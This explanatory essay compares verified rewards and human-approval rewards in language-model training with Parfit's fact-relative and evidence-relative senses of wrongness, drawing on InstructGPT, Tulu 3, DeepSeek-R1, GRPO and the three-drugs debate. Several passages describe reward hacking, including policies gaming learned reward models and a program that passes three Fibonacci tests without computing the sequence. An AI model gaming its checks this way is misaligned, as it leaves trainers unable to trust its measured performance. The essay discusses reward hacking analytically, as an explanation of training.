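# Verified Rewards and Human Approval as Fact-Relative and Evidence-Relative Training Signals

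## Two standards of judgement and two kinds of reward

A large language model learns most of what it knows by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Its developers then train it further so that it answers a question instead of just continuing it. Much of this later training uses rewards. The model writes an answer, the answer gets a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

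Scores come from two main sources. A verified reward comes from a program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code to see whether it works. An approval reward comes from people judging which of several answers they prefer, either directly or through a second model that has learned to predict their judgements. Many current models are trained on both, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists them as separate parts of the same recipe. According to Lambert, training on preferences mostly shapes style and tastes that are hard to put into numbers, while training on verified rewards improves performance on tasks whose answers can be checked.

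Moral philosophy has a distinction that looks much the same. People usually act without knowing everything that matters, so how well a choice turns out may not match how sensible it was given what they knew. We can judge a choice by the facts, by the evidence or by what the person believed, and these judgements often differ. As a reasonable first approximation, a verified reward depends on whether an answer fits the facts, and an approval reward depends on whether it fits the evidence. This mapping needs testing, because a model that learns to be right and a model that learns to answer as its evidence warrants will behave differently wherever the evidence is thin or misleading.

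### Three senses of "wrong"

The philosophical terms come from Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, in *On What Matters* (2011). Parfit starts from an ordinary sense of "wrong". People use it, as Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, reports his view, when they consider someone who knows all the morally relevant facts. Most people in most situations don't, so Parfit builds further senses out of the ordinary one. An essay on the book in The Philosophers' Magazine quotes his definitions, which come to this:

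- An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew every morally relevant fact.
- It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent held the beliefs that the available evidence gives decisive reason to hold, and those beliefs were true.
- It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent's actual beliefs about the facts were true.

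The essay describes a case in which the two standards can give different verdicts. A small child is about to eat a sweet that contains a deadly poison, and the adult standing by doesn't know it. Under Parfit's definitions, the verdicts depend on what the adult does and what there was to notice.

| What the adult does | By the facts | By the adult's evidence | By the adult's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
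| Lets the child eat; nothing hints at poison | wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Lets the child eat; sees a warning label but fails to draw the conclusion | wrong | wrong | not wrong |
| Snatches the sweet away for fun; nothing hints at poison | not wrong | wrong | wrong |

The adult who snatches the sweet saves a life by accident. Judged by the facts, this adult did nothing wrong, though most people would still want to object to something. Of the three adults, only the one who sees the label and thinks nothing of it has beliefs that don't match the evidence. That mismatch is easy to overlook, but it matters a good deal for human raters.

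The Philosophers' Magazine essay also asks whether "wrong" has several senses, or one sense that people apply relative to different bodies of information: all the facts, the available evidence, the evidence available to the person acting, or what we know even if she doesn't. It finds problems with both readings. The dispute matters little for judging a model's answer, but distinguishing these bodies of information is useful because anyone who calls a judgement evidence-relative then has to specify whose evidence they mean.

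Parfit thought the three senses serve different purposes. People deciding what to do must go by their beliefs and the available evidence, because they can't consult facts they don't have. At that point, he wrote in a line that Kiesewetter quotes, "we can ignore the fact-relative sense". (Philosophers still argue about which sense should govern a choice, often using a case in which a doctor must pick one of three drugs.) A reward, unlike advice, comes after the model has answered, so a trainer may know facts that the model had no way of knowing and can use them to score the answer.

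### How a reward changes a model

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. For any input, it assigns a probability to each possible output, and the system that runs it draws one output according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce different answers, and reinforcement learning makes use of this variation.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the training loop. The trainer picks a batch of prompts and samples several complete answers to each from the policy. A scoring procedure assigns each answer a number. The trainer calculates how much better or worse each answer scored than the others, then adjusts the policy's parameters so that the words in the better answers become a little more probable and the words in the worse ones a little less. The adjusted policy generates the next batch of answers, and the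 process repeats.

The method can only reshape answers that the policy already sometimes produces. Verma describes a search agent whose queries were all malformed, so every attempt failed in the same way and the reward stayed flat. A short round of imitation on well-formed examples fixed the problem without changing how attempts were rewarded. Some attempts then passed while others failed, so training could reinforce the successful ones.

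In the simplest set-up, the score is one number for the whole answer, with no explanation. An answer with a wrong date gets the same zero as one with a wrong sign in an equation, so it takes many examples for training to pick out which words tend to go with high scores. What the model learns therefore depends on how the score is assigned.

### Scoring by approval

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for learning from human feedback. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with GPT-3, which continued text well but followed instructions badly. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.

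Then came the comparisons. For each prompt a labeler saw between four and nine outputs and ranked them. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the data piles up quickly. On these comparisons the researchers trained a *reward model*, which reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number $r$. They fitted the numbers so that the gap between two outputs gives the probability that a labeler prefers one to the other:

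$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A and B have the same score, the reward model predicts that a labeler is equally likely to pick either. If A scores two points higher, it predicts that the labeler will pick A about 88% of the time. These predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding five to every score wouldn't change them. The researchers therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it at the average score of the labelers' own written answers.

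In the last stage, the reward model, rather than humans, scored the policy's answers to about 31,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the policy towards higher scores. They subtracted a penalty for drifting far from the starting model to guard against *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its measured reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure.

Labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained on human approval, to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the text in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%, so approval evidently carries some information about the facts.

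How much the labelers' approval can convey depends on what they could see, which was the prompt and the outputs. They had not written the prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler might misread what a customer wanted. Labelers also could not see how people would use the text. The researchers at first asked them to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it "required too much speculation" about how the text would be used. This is an early case of raters being asked to judge facts that lay outside their evidence.

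### Scoring by a check

The other procedure got its name from an open-model project, *Tulu 3* (2024): reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On paper the change from human feedback is tiny. The policy still earns a score, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. But a *verifier*, here a short program, takes the place of the reward model:

$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if output } y \text{ is correct for prompt } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

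The project set $\alpha$ to 10. A reward like this, with only two possible values, is called a *binary reward*, and most people write the values as 1 and 0. About half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were school and competition mathematics problems with known answers. The other half were instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a word limit. For these, "correct" means only that the output obeys the constraint, so a poem about the wrong person can pass if it has the right number of words.

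Lambert's chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, from the same book on human feedback, gives two examples of such checks. In the first, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and puts its final answer in a box, and a program compares the contents with 77. In the second, the model is asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and a program runs the function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and checks that it returns 0, 1 and 55. A request to explain opportunity cost has no equivalent check, so someone has to judge whether the explanation is clear, and people will differ.

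Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, adds that the method was nearly called reinforcement learning with *ground truth* rewards. The sum of primes has one right answer, which the trainer has. There are endless correct Fibonacci programs, but the trainer can test a program without having any of them. "Verifiable" covers both cases, while "ground truth" would overstate what a test suite provides.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes using such checks to train a model on mathematics, code and logic problems. The model was rewarded for matching the correct final answer or passing tests, with an additional reward for formatting. The researchers placed no constraint on the reasoning that led to the answer. During training, the model's average score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers did not use learned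 reward models for these problems because they had seen policies hack them in long training runs.

The finished *DeepSeek-R1* model trained on both kinds of reward, because no check was available for general requests such as writing. The reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, picked the better answer in each pair, and was queried four times per pair with the order shuffled. The "human preference" reward was therefore one model's prediction of another model's verdict, rather than a prediction based on rankings by 40 contractors.

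### From scores to updates

A raw score doesn't tell the training procedure which way to push. A score of 0.7 might be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, solves this by comparing each answer with other answers to the same question. The policy writes a group of answers, and each answer $i$ gets an *advantage*:

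$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes the words of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, within limits that stop any single batch from changing the policy too much.

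| Rewards of four answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | none: no update |
| 2.1, 0.3, 0.9, 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.67 | +1.34, −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 |

In a group of four answers, a single right answer is reinforced more strongly than each of two right answers. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the group provides no training signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation of the group's rewards also sets the strength of the whole update for that question, so an evenly split group has the greatest effect.

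The rewards 2.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5 are invented, but they are typical of what a reward model returns, and the formula handles them in the same way. The original version of GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath*, took its scores from a reward model. As Bay and Yearick put it, GRPO "does not decide truth by itself". If training on checked answers is fact-relative and training on approval is evidence-relative, the difference must lie entirely in how the scores were produced.

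The formula also takes no account of how the policy reached an answer. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the primes question, three with careful working that slips at the end and one with nonsense that happens to finish on 77. The nonsense gets +1.73. Like the adult's snatching of the sweet for fun, it is fine by the facts and indefensible on any other basis. The reward on a single question doesn't distinguish sound working from nonsense, but over thousands of questions sound working will reach the right answer far more often, so training should still favour it on average.

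### The proposed matching

The case for pairing verified rewards with the fact-relative standard is fairly clear. The correct answer is 77 whatever the model believed or had grounds to believe, and the reward depends on whether the model gives that answer. The case for pairing approval rewards with the evidence-relative standard is that raters mostly lack the facts, so they judge whether a response seems accurate and useful given what they know. Both pairings, however, are open to serious doubt.

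A check may provide only evidence of the fact. In the primes example, the check is about as close to the fact as it can be, since the program compares the answer with the number the question asks for. The Fibonacci tests cover only three inputs, so a program that returns 0, 1 and 55 for those inputs and wrong values for all others earns the full reward without computing Fibonacci numbers. Checks can also reject correct answers. *Tulu 3* reports that looking for the final answer in several formats instead of one sometimes raised measured scores on competition problems by up to 10 points, because the stricter check had rejected answers over their formatting. To the extent that such errors occur, a verified reward is evidence-relative, and the evidence is whatever the verifier checks.

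Approval may not track the evidence, because raters reward what they *believe* to be good, which can differ from what their evidence supports. A rater can miss a contradiction between two paragraphs of an answer, just as the adult missed the meaning of the label, and so form a mistaken belief even though the evidence was available. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, two labelers comparing the same outputs agreed about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreements must be matters of taste, where neither labeler is mistaken. But where they disagreed about accuracy and the evidence favoured one answer, at least one of them had departed from the evidence. The reward model then adds its own errors, since it predicted the choices of the labelers it had trained on only 72% of the time. Strictly, an approval reward estimates a belief-relative verdict, and whether it comes close to an evidence-relative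 one depends on how careful and well informed the raters are.

Evidence-relative judgements also depend on whose evidence is used. Parfit's definitions refer to the evidence of the person who acts, and in training the model is the one acting. The rater has different evidence, and may have more or less of it. Suppose a user asks who won a match that took place after the model's training text ended, and the model can't look it up but the rater does. Given the rater's evidence, the winner's name is the best answer and "I don't know" is a poor one, but given the model's evidence, "I don't know" is right and any name would be a guess. Now suppose a user pastes in a 200-page contract and asks for the main risks, and the rater skims ten pages before scoring the reply. Here the model has the better evidence, and the rater may think a warning drawn from page 140 was made up.

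The claim that approval is evidence-relative could mean that approval rewards what the rater's evidence supports or what the model's evidence supports. The first is plausible when raters are careful. The second is much harder to achieve, because the rater would have to work out what evidence the model had and ignore everything else they knew. A rater who has looked up the result of a match will usually score the model's answer against that result, and so give the same scores as a program with an answer key.

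## Should a choice be judged by the facts or by the evidence?

Moral philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether what a person ought to do depends on the facts or on her own view of them. G. E. Moore argued in 1912 that it depends on the facts. W. D. Ross agreed in 1930 but had changed his mind by 1939. Most of the recent debate centers on a single example. Donald Regan introduced its structure in 1980, Frank Jackson gave it its usual medical form in 1991, and Michael Zimmerman based much of his theory of obligation on it in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008).

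### The doctor and the three drugs

Jill is a doctor, and her patient John has a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. She has three drugs. Drug B would cure him partly. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but nothing in Jill's evidence favours either. Without any drug, the complaint becomes permanent. Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, gives the values that Zimmerman attached to these outcomes:

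| Option | If A is the cure | If C is the cure | Average on Jill's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | +50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | +40 | +40 | +40 |
| Drug C | −100 | +50 | −25 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In fact A is the cure, though Jill can't know that. A guess between A and C is worth −25 on average, while B is worth 40 for certain. Now suppose Jill had a hint, and on the strength of it gave A a probability $p$ of being the cure. The value of giving A would then be

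$$50p - 100(1 - p) = 150p - 100$$

which is more than 40 only when $p$ is above 14/15, or about 93%. With these values, the step up from a partial to a complete cure doesn't justify a risk of death greater than one in fifteen.

Almost everyone thinks Jill should give B, even though she knows it is not the best option. Whichever of A and C is the cure would do John ten points more good than B. A and C each have a 50% chance of being best, and B has none. So if Jill followed the rule "do whatever is most likely to be best", she would give A or C and accept a 50% chance that John dies.

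*Objectivism* is the view that a person ought to do whatever is in fact best, so Jill ought to give A. *Prospectivism*, Zimmerman's view, is that she ought to do whatever has the highest expected value given her evidence, so she ought to give B. (Zimmerman writes "expectable" value, because he also averages over the person's uncertainty about what is valuable.) Prospectivism is one form of what Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, calls *perspectivism*, the view that what we ought to do depends on our beliefs, knowledge or evidence. The simplest belief-based version, on which we ought to do whatever we believe is best, gives Jill no answer, since there is no option that she believes is best. Kiesewetter instead objects that going by belief would let people escape an obligation by failing to believe an inconvenient truth.

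Parfit distinguishes several senses of "wrong", so on his view more than one of these verdicts can be right. Zimmerman, Kiesewetter and the objectivists think only one can be right, because a person who wonders what she ought to do is asking one question.

### The argument from conscientious choice

If Jill's evidence were simply misleading, an objectivist would have an easy answer. Littlejohn's *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty* describes a version in which all the evidence points to C as the complete cure, but C kills the patient. The objectivist can reply that giving C was wrong but excusable, since the doctor was trying to do what was best. Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* treats such blameless wrongdoing as common. If I take your jacket from a cloakroom because it looks exactly like mine, I violate your rights, though nobody should blame me.

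Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, doubts that taking the jacket is a *moral* wrong rather than a mistake like a wrong turn on the way to the party. If I found strange keys in the pocket and went back to swap the jackets, it would be odd to think I owed you compensation. But an objectivist can say that my excuse cancels the debt, so the example does little to settle the question.

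In the three-drug case, however, the excuse doesn't fit. Jill is not trying to do what is best and failing. She is deliberately passing it up. Zimmerman's argument starts from there, and in Smith's account it runs roughly as follows:

1. A morally conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall.
2. A conscientious person in Jill's position would give drug B.
3. Jill knows that B is not the best option, so if she accepted objectivism she would believe that giving B was wrong.
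4. Giving B is therefore not wrong, and objectivism is false.

Kiesewetter has a version that doesn't mention conscience. A rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do. A doctor who believed in objectivism would think she ought not to give B, because giving B rules out giving the cure. To be rational, she would then have to accept a 50% risk of killing John in order to clear up his skin.

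### How objectivists reply

Graham rejects the first premise. In a 2010 defence of objectivism, he argued that wrongs differ in seriousness and that a conscientious person cares most about avoiding the grave ones. A later chapter, *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness*, also treats a conscientious person's concern to avoid wrongdoing as a matter of degree. Giving B is a slight wrong, while killing John would be a terrible one. As Hurka explains, Jill can try to minimise the expected seriousness of her wrongdoing rather than its probability.

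We can measure the seriousness of a wrong by how far the act falls short of the best one available. B falls short by 10 for certain, while a guess falls short by either 0 or 150, which averages 75. So Jill should give B, even though it is certain to be wrong. But on this measure, Graham's rule always ranks the options the same way expected value does, because the best available result in each situation is the same whichever option Jill picks. Graham and Zimmerman would then give every doctor the same advice and disagree only about whether to call B wrong.

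Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, asks where the instruction to give B comes from, since objectivism ranks acts by the facts and contains no rule about risk. Graham (2010) answered that "Jill ought to give B" uses a practical "ought" about means and ends, not a moral one. The devil might use the same "ought" in preferring a plague to an earthquake because the plague would cause more suffering. Smith objects that Jill ought to give B even if she has no interest in acting morally. Graham later tied this "ought" to the goals that Jill ideally should have, but Smith replies that this ideal is a moral one. Smith seems right, because a doctor who gambled with a patient's life over a skin complaint would be open to moral criticism whatever her goals were.

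Another way to save objectivism is to make the obligation conditional. Littlejohn suggests that Jill may really be thinking that she ought to give B, given that she doesn't know whether A or C is the cure and that a wrong guess could be disastrous. Unconditionally, she still ought to give A. He compares her to an academic adviser whose student would do best at law school but will never apply. The adviser can in good conscience recommend a good graduate programme in philosophy, because it is the best option the student is willing to pursue.

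The comparison is imperfect because the student knows which option is better and refuses it, whereas Jill would gladly give the cure if she could identify it. Littlejohn also concedes that an objectivist who argues this way still has to explain how such conditional obligations work.

### Turning the argument on prospectivism

Even people who don't want to defend objectivism have criticized Zimmerman's argument. Smith imagines that Jill is unsure about moral theory and has evidence that objectivism is 99.98% likely to be true. It would still be wise of her to give B, although she would run a 99.98% risk of doing wrong, and the same holds at 99.998%. Zimmerman accepts that conscientious people sometimes risk doing wrong, so he has to explain why being certain of doing wrong should be so different from being almost certain of it.

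The same reasoning can refute prospectivism. In another of Smith's cases, a doctor, Harry, has a patient with a tremor. He can leave it alone or try one of two treatments. If he leaves it alone, the patient might lose the use of a foot, and the worst total value is −30. With either treatment, the patient might lose the use of a hand, and the worst totals are −110 and −160. Harry has no idea how likely these outcomes are, but a reliable senior colleague tells him that leaving the tremor alone would not maximise expected value. A conscientious doctor might well leave it alone anyway, knowing that this is wrong according to prospectivism.

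By Zimmerman's reasoning, prospectivism would then be false, and the true theory would be that we should minimize the worst possible loss. Smith calls this "clearly a wild conclusion" and thinks the argument is at fault. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, points out that the case is a counterexample only to versions of prospectivism that use the beliefs a reasonable person would have. If Harry's own beliefs are what matter, he learns too little from his colleague's remark to change which option is best for him.

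Littlejohn's example raises the same problem using arithmetic. A patient will feel very ill without treatment (−100), and drug B would make her much better (+40). The doctor's former statistics professor offers two more drugs, one that cures quickly (+80) and one that kills slowly (−200). He will reveal which one cures if the doctor can answer a question about a stock of widgets. 60% of them come from Betaville, where 6% are defective, and 40% come from Alphatown, where 3% are defective. The doctor must work out how likely it is that a defective widget came from Betaville. If she gets this wrong, the professor will still name a drug, but he will mentally toss a coin to decide whether to tell the truth. The doctor answers 75%, and the professor says that drug A is the cure.

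The answer is correct. Out of every 100 widgets, Betaville supplies 3.6 defective ones and Alphatown 1.2, and 3.6 is 75% of 4.8. The doctor's evidence therefore establishes that A is the cure, and giving A is the prospectively best act. But a doctor who is bad at statistics would be reckless to rely on it. If $q$ is the probability that she got the sum right, then A is the cure with probability $(1 + q)/2$, and the value of giving it is

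$$80 \cdot \frac{1+q}{2} - 200 \cdot \frac{1-q}{2} = 140q - 60$$

This exceeds B's 40 only when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. Below that, she ought in some sense to give B, even though her evidence proves that A would be better.

Zimmerman could count the doctor's record at statistics as part of her evidence. Littlejohn answers that some of us have little evidence about how well we handle such problems. If we rely on the doctor's confidence instead, then an overconfident doctor ought to give A and a timid one ought to give B, which can't be right. The example shows that the phrase "what the evidence supports" is incomplete, since the evidence may support a conclusion that the doctor can't reliably reach. Mason proposes the standard of a reasonable agent, who is good enough at estimating probabilities without being perfectly rational. This standard is sensible but vague, and it means that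 a less reasonable person will sometimes be unable to follow prospectivism's instructions.

Evidence about values raises a further problem. Littlejohn describes a father choosing between two vaccines for his daughter. They protect equally well against cervical cancer, but one also protects against HPV, and he refuses that one because he wants the risk of infection to deter her from premarital sex. If his outlook counts as evidence about what is valuable, his choice may be acceptable under prospectivism. Jill's case doesn't support that conclusion, because she is ignorant only about drugs.

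Zimmerman (2006), in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, conceded that there may be no very helpful answer for someone who doesn't know what she ought to do. His later position, as Smith reports it, is that she ought to do what is prospectively best whether or not she knows what it is. But an objectivist could equally tell Jill that she ought to do what is actually best whether or not she knows what it is. Mason therefore drops the appeal to guidance and relies on a distinction between goodness, which belongs to states of affairs, and rightness, which ranks acts. A complete cure is better than a partial one, but we agree about Jill because, morally, nobody should run a large risk of a terrible outcome for a small gain. This is a better argument than the one from conscience, though it won't persuade an objectivist like Fred Feldman, who considered a similar case and insisted that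 the doctor ought to give the drug that would in fact be best.

### The argument from advice

The best argument for objectivism involves advice from someone better informed. Suppose Jill asks her colleague Jack, who knows that A is the cure, what she ought to do. He will say "You ought to give A", which seems to be true and to answer the question she asked. Yet on the evidence Jill has when she asks, she ought to give B.

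Graham makes a related point, which goes back to Ross's early work. When we learn something new, we usually feel that we have found out what our obligation was all along, not that it has changed. Spelman thinks we can also feel that it has changed. A doctor who learns that someone has switched the labels on two syringes may well think that her obligation is different *now*.

Zimmerman's first reply, in 2006 and again in 2008, was that Jack's statement is false but that he may be right to make it because of the good it will do. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, finds this hard to believe, since nobody would take Jack's answer for a justified lie. Mason treats Jack's statement as shorthand for "the evidence from my point of view points to A", and adds that Jill would naturally ask what the evidence was. This describes the conversation well, but if Jack is talking about his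 evidence and Jill about hers, they aren't disagreeing when he says "No, give A", and she has nothing to retract when she comes to agree with him. Kiesewetter thinks that any good account has to let them talk about the same thing.

His own solution is that what Jill ought to do at noon depends on the evidence available to her at noon, whenever the question comes up. By noon Jack will have told her about A, so his advice is true when he gives it. The view also gives sensible answers when communication fails. If Jill can't hear Jack, or hears him but has good reason to distrust him, she ought to give B. If her distrust is unreasonable, she ought to give A, because the evidence was available to her.

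In a later paper, Kiesewetter adds that the relevant evidence is what Jill would have if she acted on all her decisive reasons in the meantime. A doctor who had decisive reason to ask Jack and didn't bother can't use her ignorance as an excuse. A harder case is a bystander who knows the cure, keeps it to himself and tells Jill that she ought to give B. On Kiesewetter's view, the bystander's remark is true. Kiesewetter argues that it is objectionable because it falsely implies that the bystander has used the best information he could offer.

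In 2014 Zimmerman proposed a different answer. When Jill asks Jack what she ought to do, she is asking what she would be obliged to do later if both of them did everything they ought to do in the meantime. Kiesewetter tests this with a case in which Jack knows the cure but only shrugs when Jill asks. If Jack had behaved as he should, Jill would know which drug to give, and it wouldn't be B. So in Zimmerman's sense she can be sure that B is wrong, though any conscientious doctor would give it. Zimmerman had raised this same objection against objectivism. Kiesewetter repairs the answer by asking only what would follow if *Jill* did everything she ought.

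The advice argument also gives objectivists less support than they need, because most advisers don't know all the facts. A blog post, *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), points out that we are just as happy for an adviser with better but still incomplete evidence to say "ought". With Zimmerman's values, a colleague who was 80% sure that A was the cure should tell Jill to give B, since A's expected value would be only 20. At 95% it would be 42.5, and the colleague should recommend A. Good advice therefore depends on the best information that anyone present can supply.

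### One question or two

The same blog post suggests that the two sides may be answering different questions. On this view, Jill should ultimately care about how well things actually go, which is a matter of degree, but she should choose based on her evidence, because that gives her the best prospect of getting what matters. Smith defends a more formal version, with a top tier of principles about what is objectively right and a lower tier of decision guides for people who can't apply those principles directly. "Maximise expected value" is one such guide, and someone in Harry's position, who can't use it, can move down to a simpler one.

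Zimmerman objects that Jill wants one answer about what to do, and the two-question view gives her two. Kiesewetter agrees that she can consistently believe she ought to give A relative to the facts and B relative to her evidence. But she can't rationally intend both to give A and not to give it, so only one of these oughts can settle what she does. Defenders of the two-question view can accept this, since they never proposed that she act on both. A perspectivist may then fairly claim to be right about which ought should guide her choice.

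Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, raise a harder problem for anyone who treats the objective "ought" as the ideal guide. In their example, 100 miners are trapped in one of two shafts that are about to flood. If you block the right shaft, all of them live. If you block the wrong one, all of them drown, and if you block neither, ten die. You don't know where the miners are, but you know that you objectively ought to block whichever shaft they are in. Doing that is a way of blocking a shaft, so you also know that you objectively ought to block *a* shaft. Yet given your evidence, you should block neither.

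Jill is in the same position. She knows that she objectively ought to give A or C, but she would be reckless to act on that knowledge. Parfit set the fact-relative sense aside in such decisions because he thought people can't try to follow it in place of their beliefs. Muñoz and Spencer reply that people can to some extent.

The aim therefore has to include how much better or worse each result would be, not just whether an act is objectively right, because the difference between ten points and a death makes B the sensible choice. The blog post supports a similar conclusion with a different argument. A person whose goal was to avoid acting wrongly could achieve it by becoming so incompetent that she had hardly any obligations left. One commenter replied that making yourself incompetent would itself be wrong. The post's author responded with the case of someone who expects to wrongly choose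 a second-best option, then learns that she may lose both of her good options through no fault of her own. Losing them would spare her a wrong act, but no conscientious person would welcome it.

Which view is right would determine what a training signal should measure. If objectivism is right, a false answer was the wrong one to give, however good the evidence for it, so a score based on the facts measures the quality of the choice. If prospectivism is right, such a score mixes the quality of the choice with luck, and a fair score would depend on the evidence available to the policy when it answered. On the two-question view, the facts determine how good each result is, while the policy's evidence determines which answer it should have chosen.

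## Rewarding the right answer and rewarding the value of the result

Training on a verified reward gives facts and evidence separate roles, much as the two-question view does. The trainer scores answers by the facts, but the policy has to answer before it is scored, so it can only learn which answers tend to score well on similar inputs. Real checks make mistakes, but we will assume for now that the check is perfect in order to isolate the effect of the reward itself.

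### How scoring by the facts trains choices based on evidence

Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the policy's output, and $s$ the facts that determine the reward $R(y, s)$. In the drug case, $x$ is what Jill knows about John, $y$ is the drug she gives, and $s$ is whether A or C is the cure. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x P(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, Q(x, y), \qquad Q(x, y) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, R(y, s)$$

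$Q(x, y)$ is the average reward for answering $x$ with $y$ across all the situations in which $x$ comes up. For each input, $J$ contains a weighted average of these $Q$ values, and the policy sets the weights. A weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the largest value, so the best policy answers each input with the output that has the highest expected reward given that input.

The reward depends on $s$, but the policy can respond only to $x$. So a fact-relative reward trains behaviour that is relative to the learner's own evidence, which consists of the input and whatever its parameters encode about which facts tend to go with such inputs. If the reward measures value, it trains the policy to follow Zimmerman's rule of maximizing expected value.

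Most questions people ask a language model involve no chance. A person's birthday, for example, is a fixed date. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that once a model has answered, the objective probability that it is right is either 0 or 1, though a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain. A policy that could memorize every answer would not need to weigh probabilities. Real policies can't, so they treat many questions alike, and the probability that matters is how often a given kind of answer succeeds across all of them.

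This also resolves Littlejohn's puzzle about the widgets, at least for a policy. The doctor couldn't tell how far to trust her own sum, but a policy trained on many similar cases doesn't have to. Each wrong sum lowers the average reward for relying on its arithmetic, so training accounts for its errors.

The derivation assumes that the policy explores enough, since training can only reinforce outputs that the policy sometimes tries. It also assumes that the training cases resemble the cases where the policy is later used. Suppose A was the cure in 97% of the training cases, so the policy learned to give A. If the hospital then changes supplier and A becomes the cure only half the time, the policy will still give A, because that was the best choice on the training evidence.

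A less obvious assumption is that the policy can change its answer to one input without changing its answers to others. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its inputs, so it can't quite do this, and several experiments below go wrong as a result.

### The drug case as a reward

A trainer could turn Jill's choice into a training task by constructing thousands of such cases, with A as the cure in half and C in the other half. The trainer could then use a binary reward, which is 1 for the drug that is in fact best and 0 for any other, or a *graded reward*, which equals the value of the patient's outcome.

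| Output | Average binary reward | Average graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.5 | −25 |
| Drug B | 0 | +40 |
| Drug C | 0.5 | −25 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 |

The binary reward trains the policy to guess, and the graded reward trains it to give B. Both rewards are entirely fact-relative, and under both the policy learns to do what its evidence favours, but they differ in what counts as success. Littlejohn remarks that giving B "maximizes the chance of wrongdoing", and the binary reward trains the policy to minimize that chance.

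For example, suppose GRPO samples a group of four answers, one A, one C and two Bs, and A is the cure. The binary rewards give A an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so training discourages B as much as it discourages C, which would have killed the patient. When C is the cure, the advantages of A and C are swapped. Averaged over both situations, the advantage is +0.58 for A and C and −0.58 for B. With graded rewards, the averages are −0.52 for A and C and +0.52 for B.

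The binary reward is more dangerous when the evidence hints at which drug is the cure. If A is 60% likely to be the cure, the policy learns to give A every time. It then cures 60 of every hundred patients and kills 40, for an average value of −10, compared with 40 for giving B.

The trainer could instead give a binary reward of 1 whenever the patient ends up better than before. B would then always earn 1, while a guess would earn 1 only half the time. But this reward treats a partial cure as equal to a complete one, so the policy would still give B even if it were 99% sure that A was the complete cure. Because a binary reward has only two values, the trainer has to decide in advance which differences between results to ignore.

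Even a graded reward can fail if the training procedure discards the size of the differences between rewards, as standard GRPO can. In the example with the 60% hint, suppose the policy has already stopped giving C, so every answer in a group is A or B. B always earns 40, while A earns 50 if it is the cure and −100 if it isn't. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap of 10 and the gap of 140 equally large. The updates then favour A in 60% of cases and B in 40%, with equal strength, so on balance the policy learns to give A. If the trainer subtracts the mean but doesn't divide, the gaps keep their sizes and the policy learns to give B.

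### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

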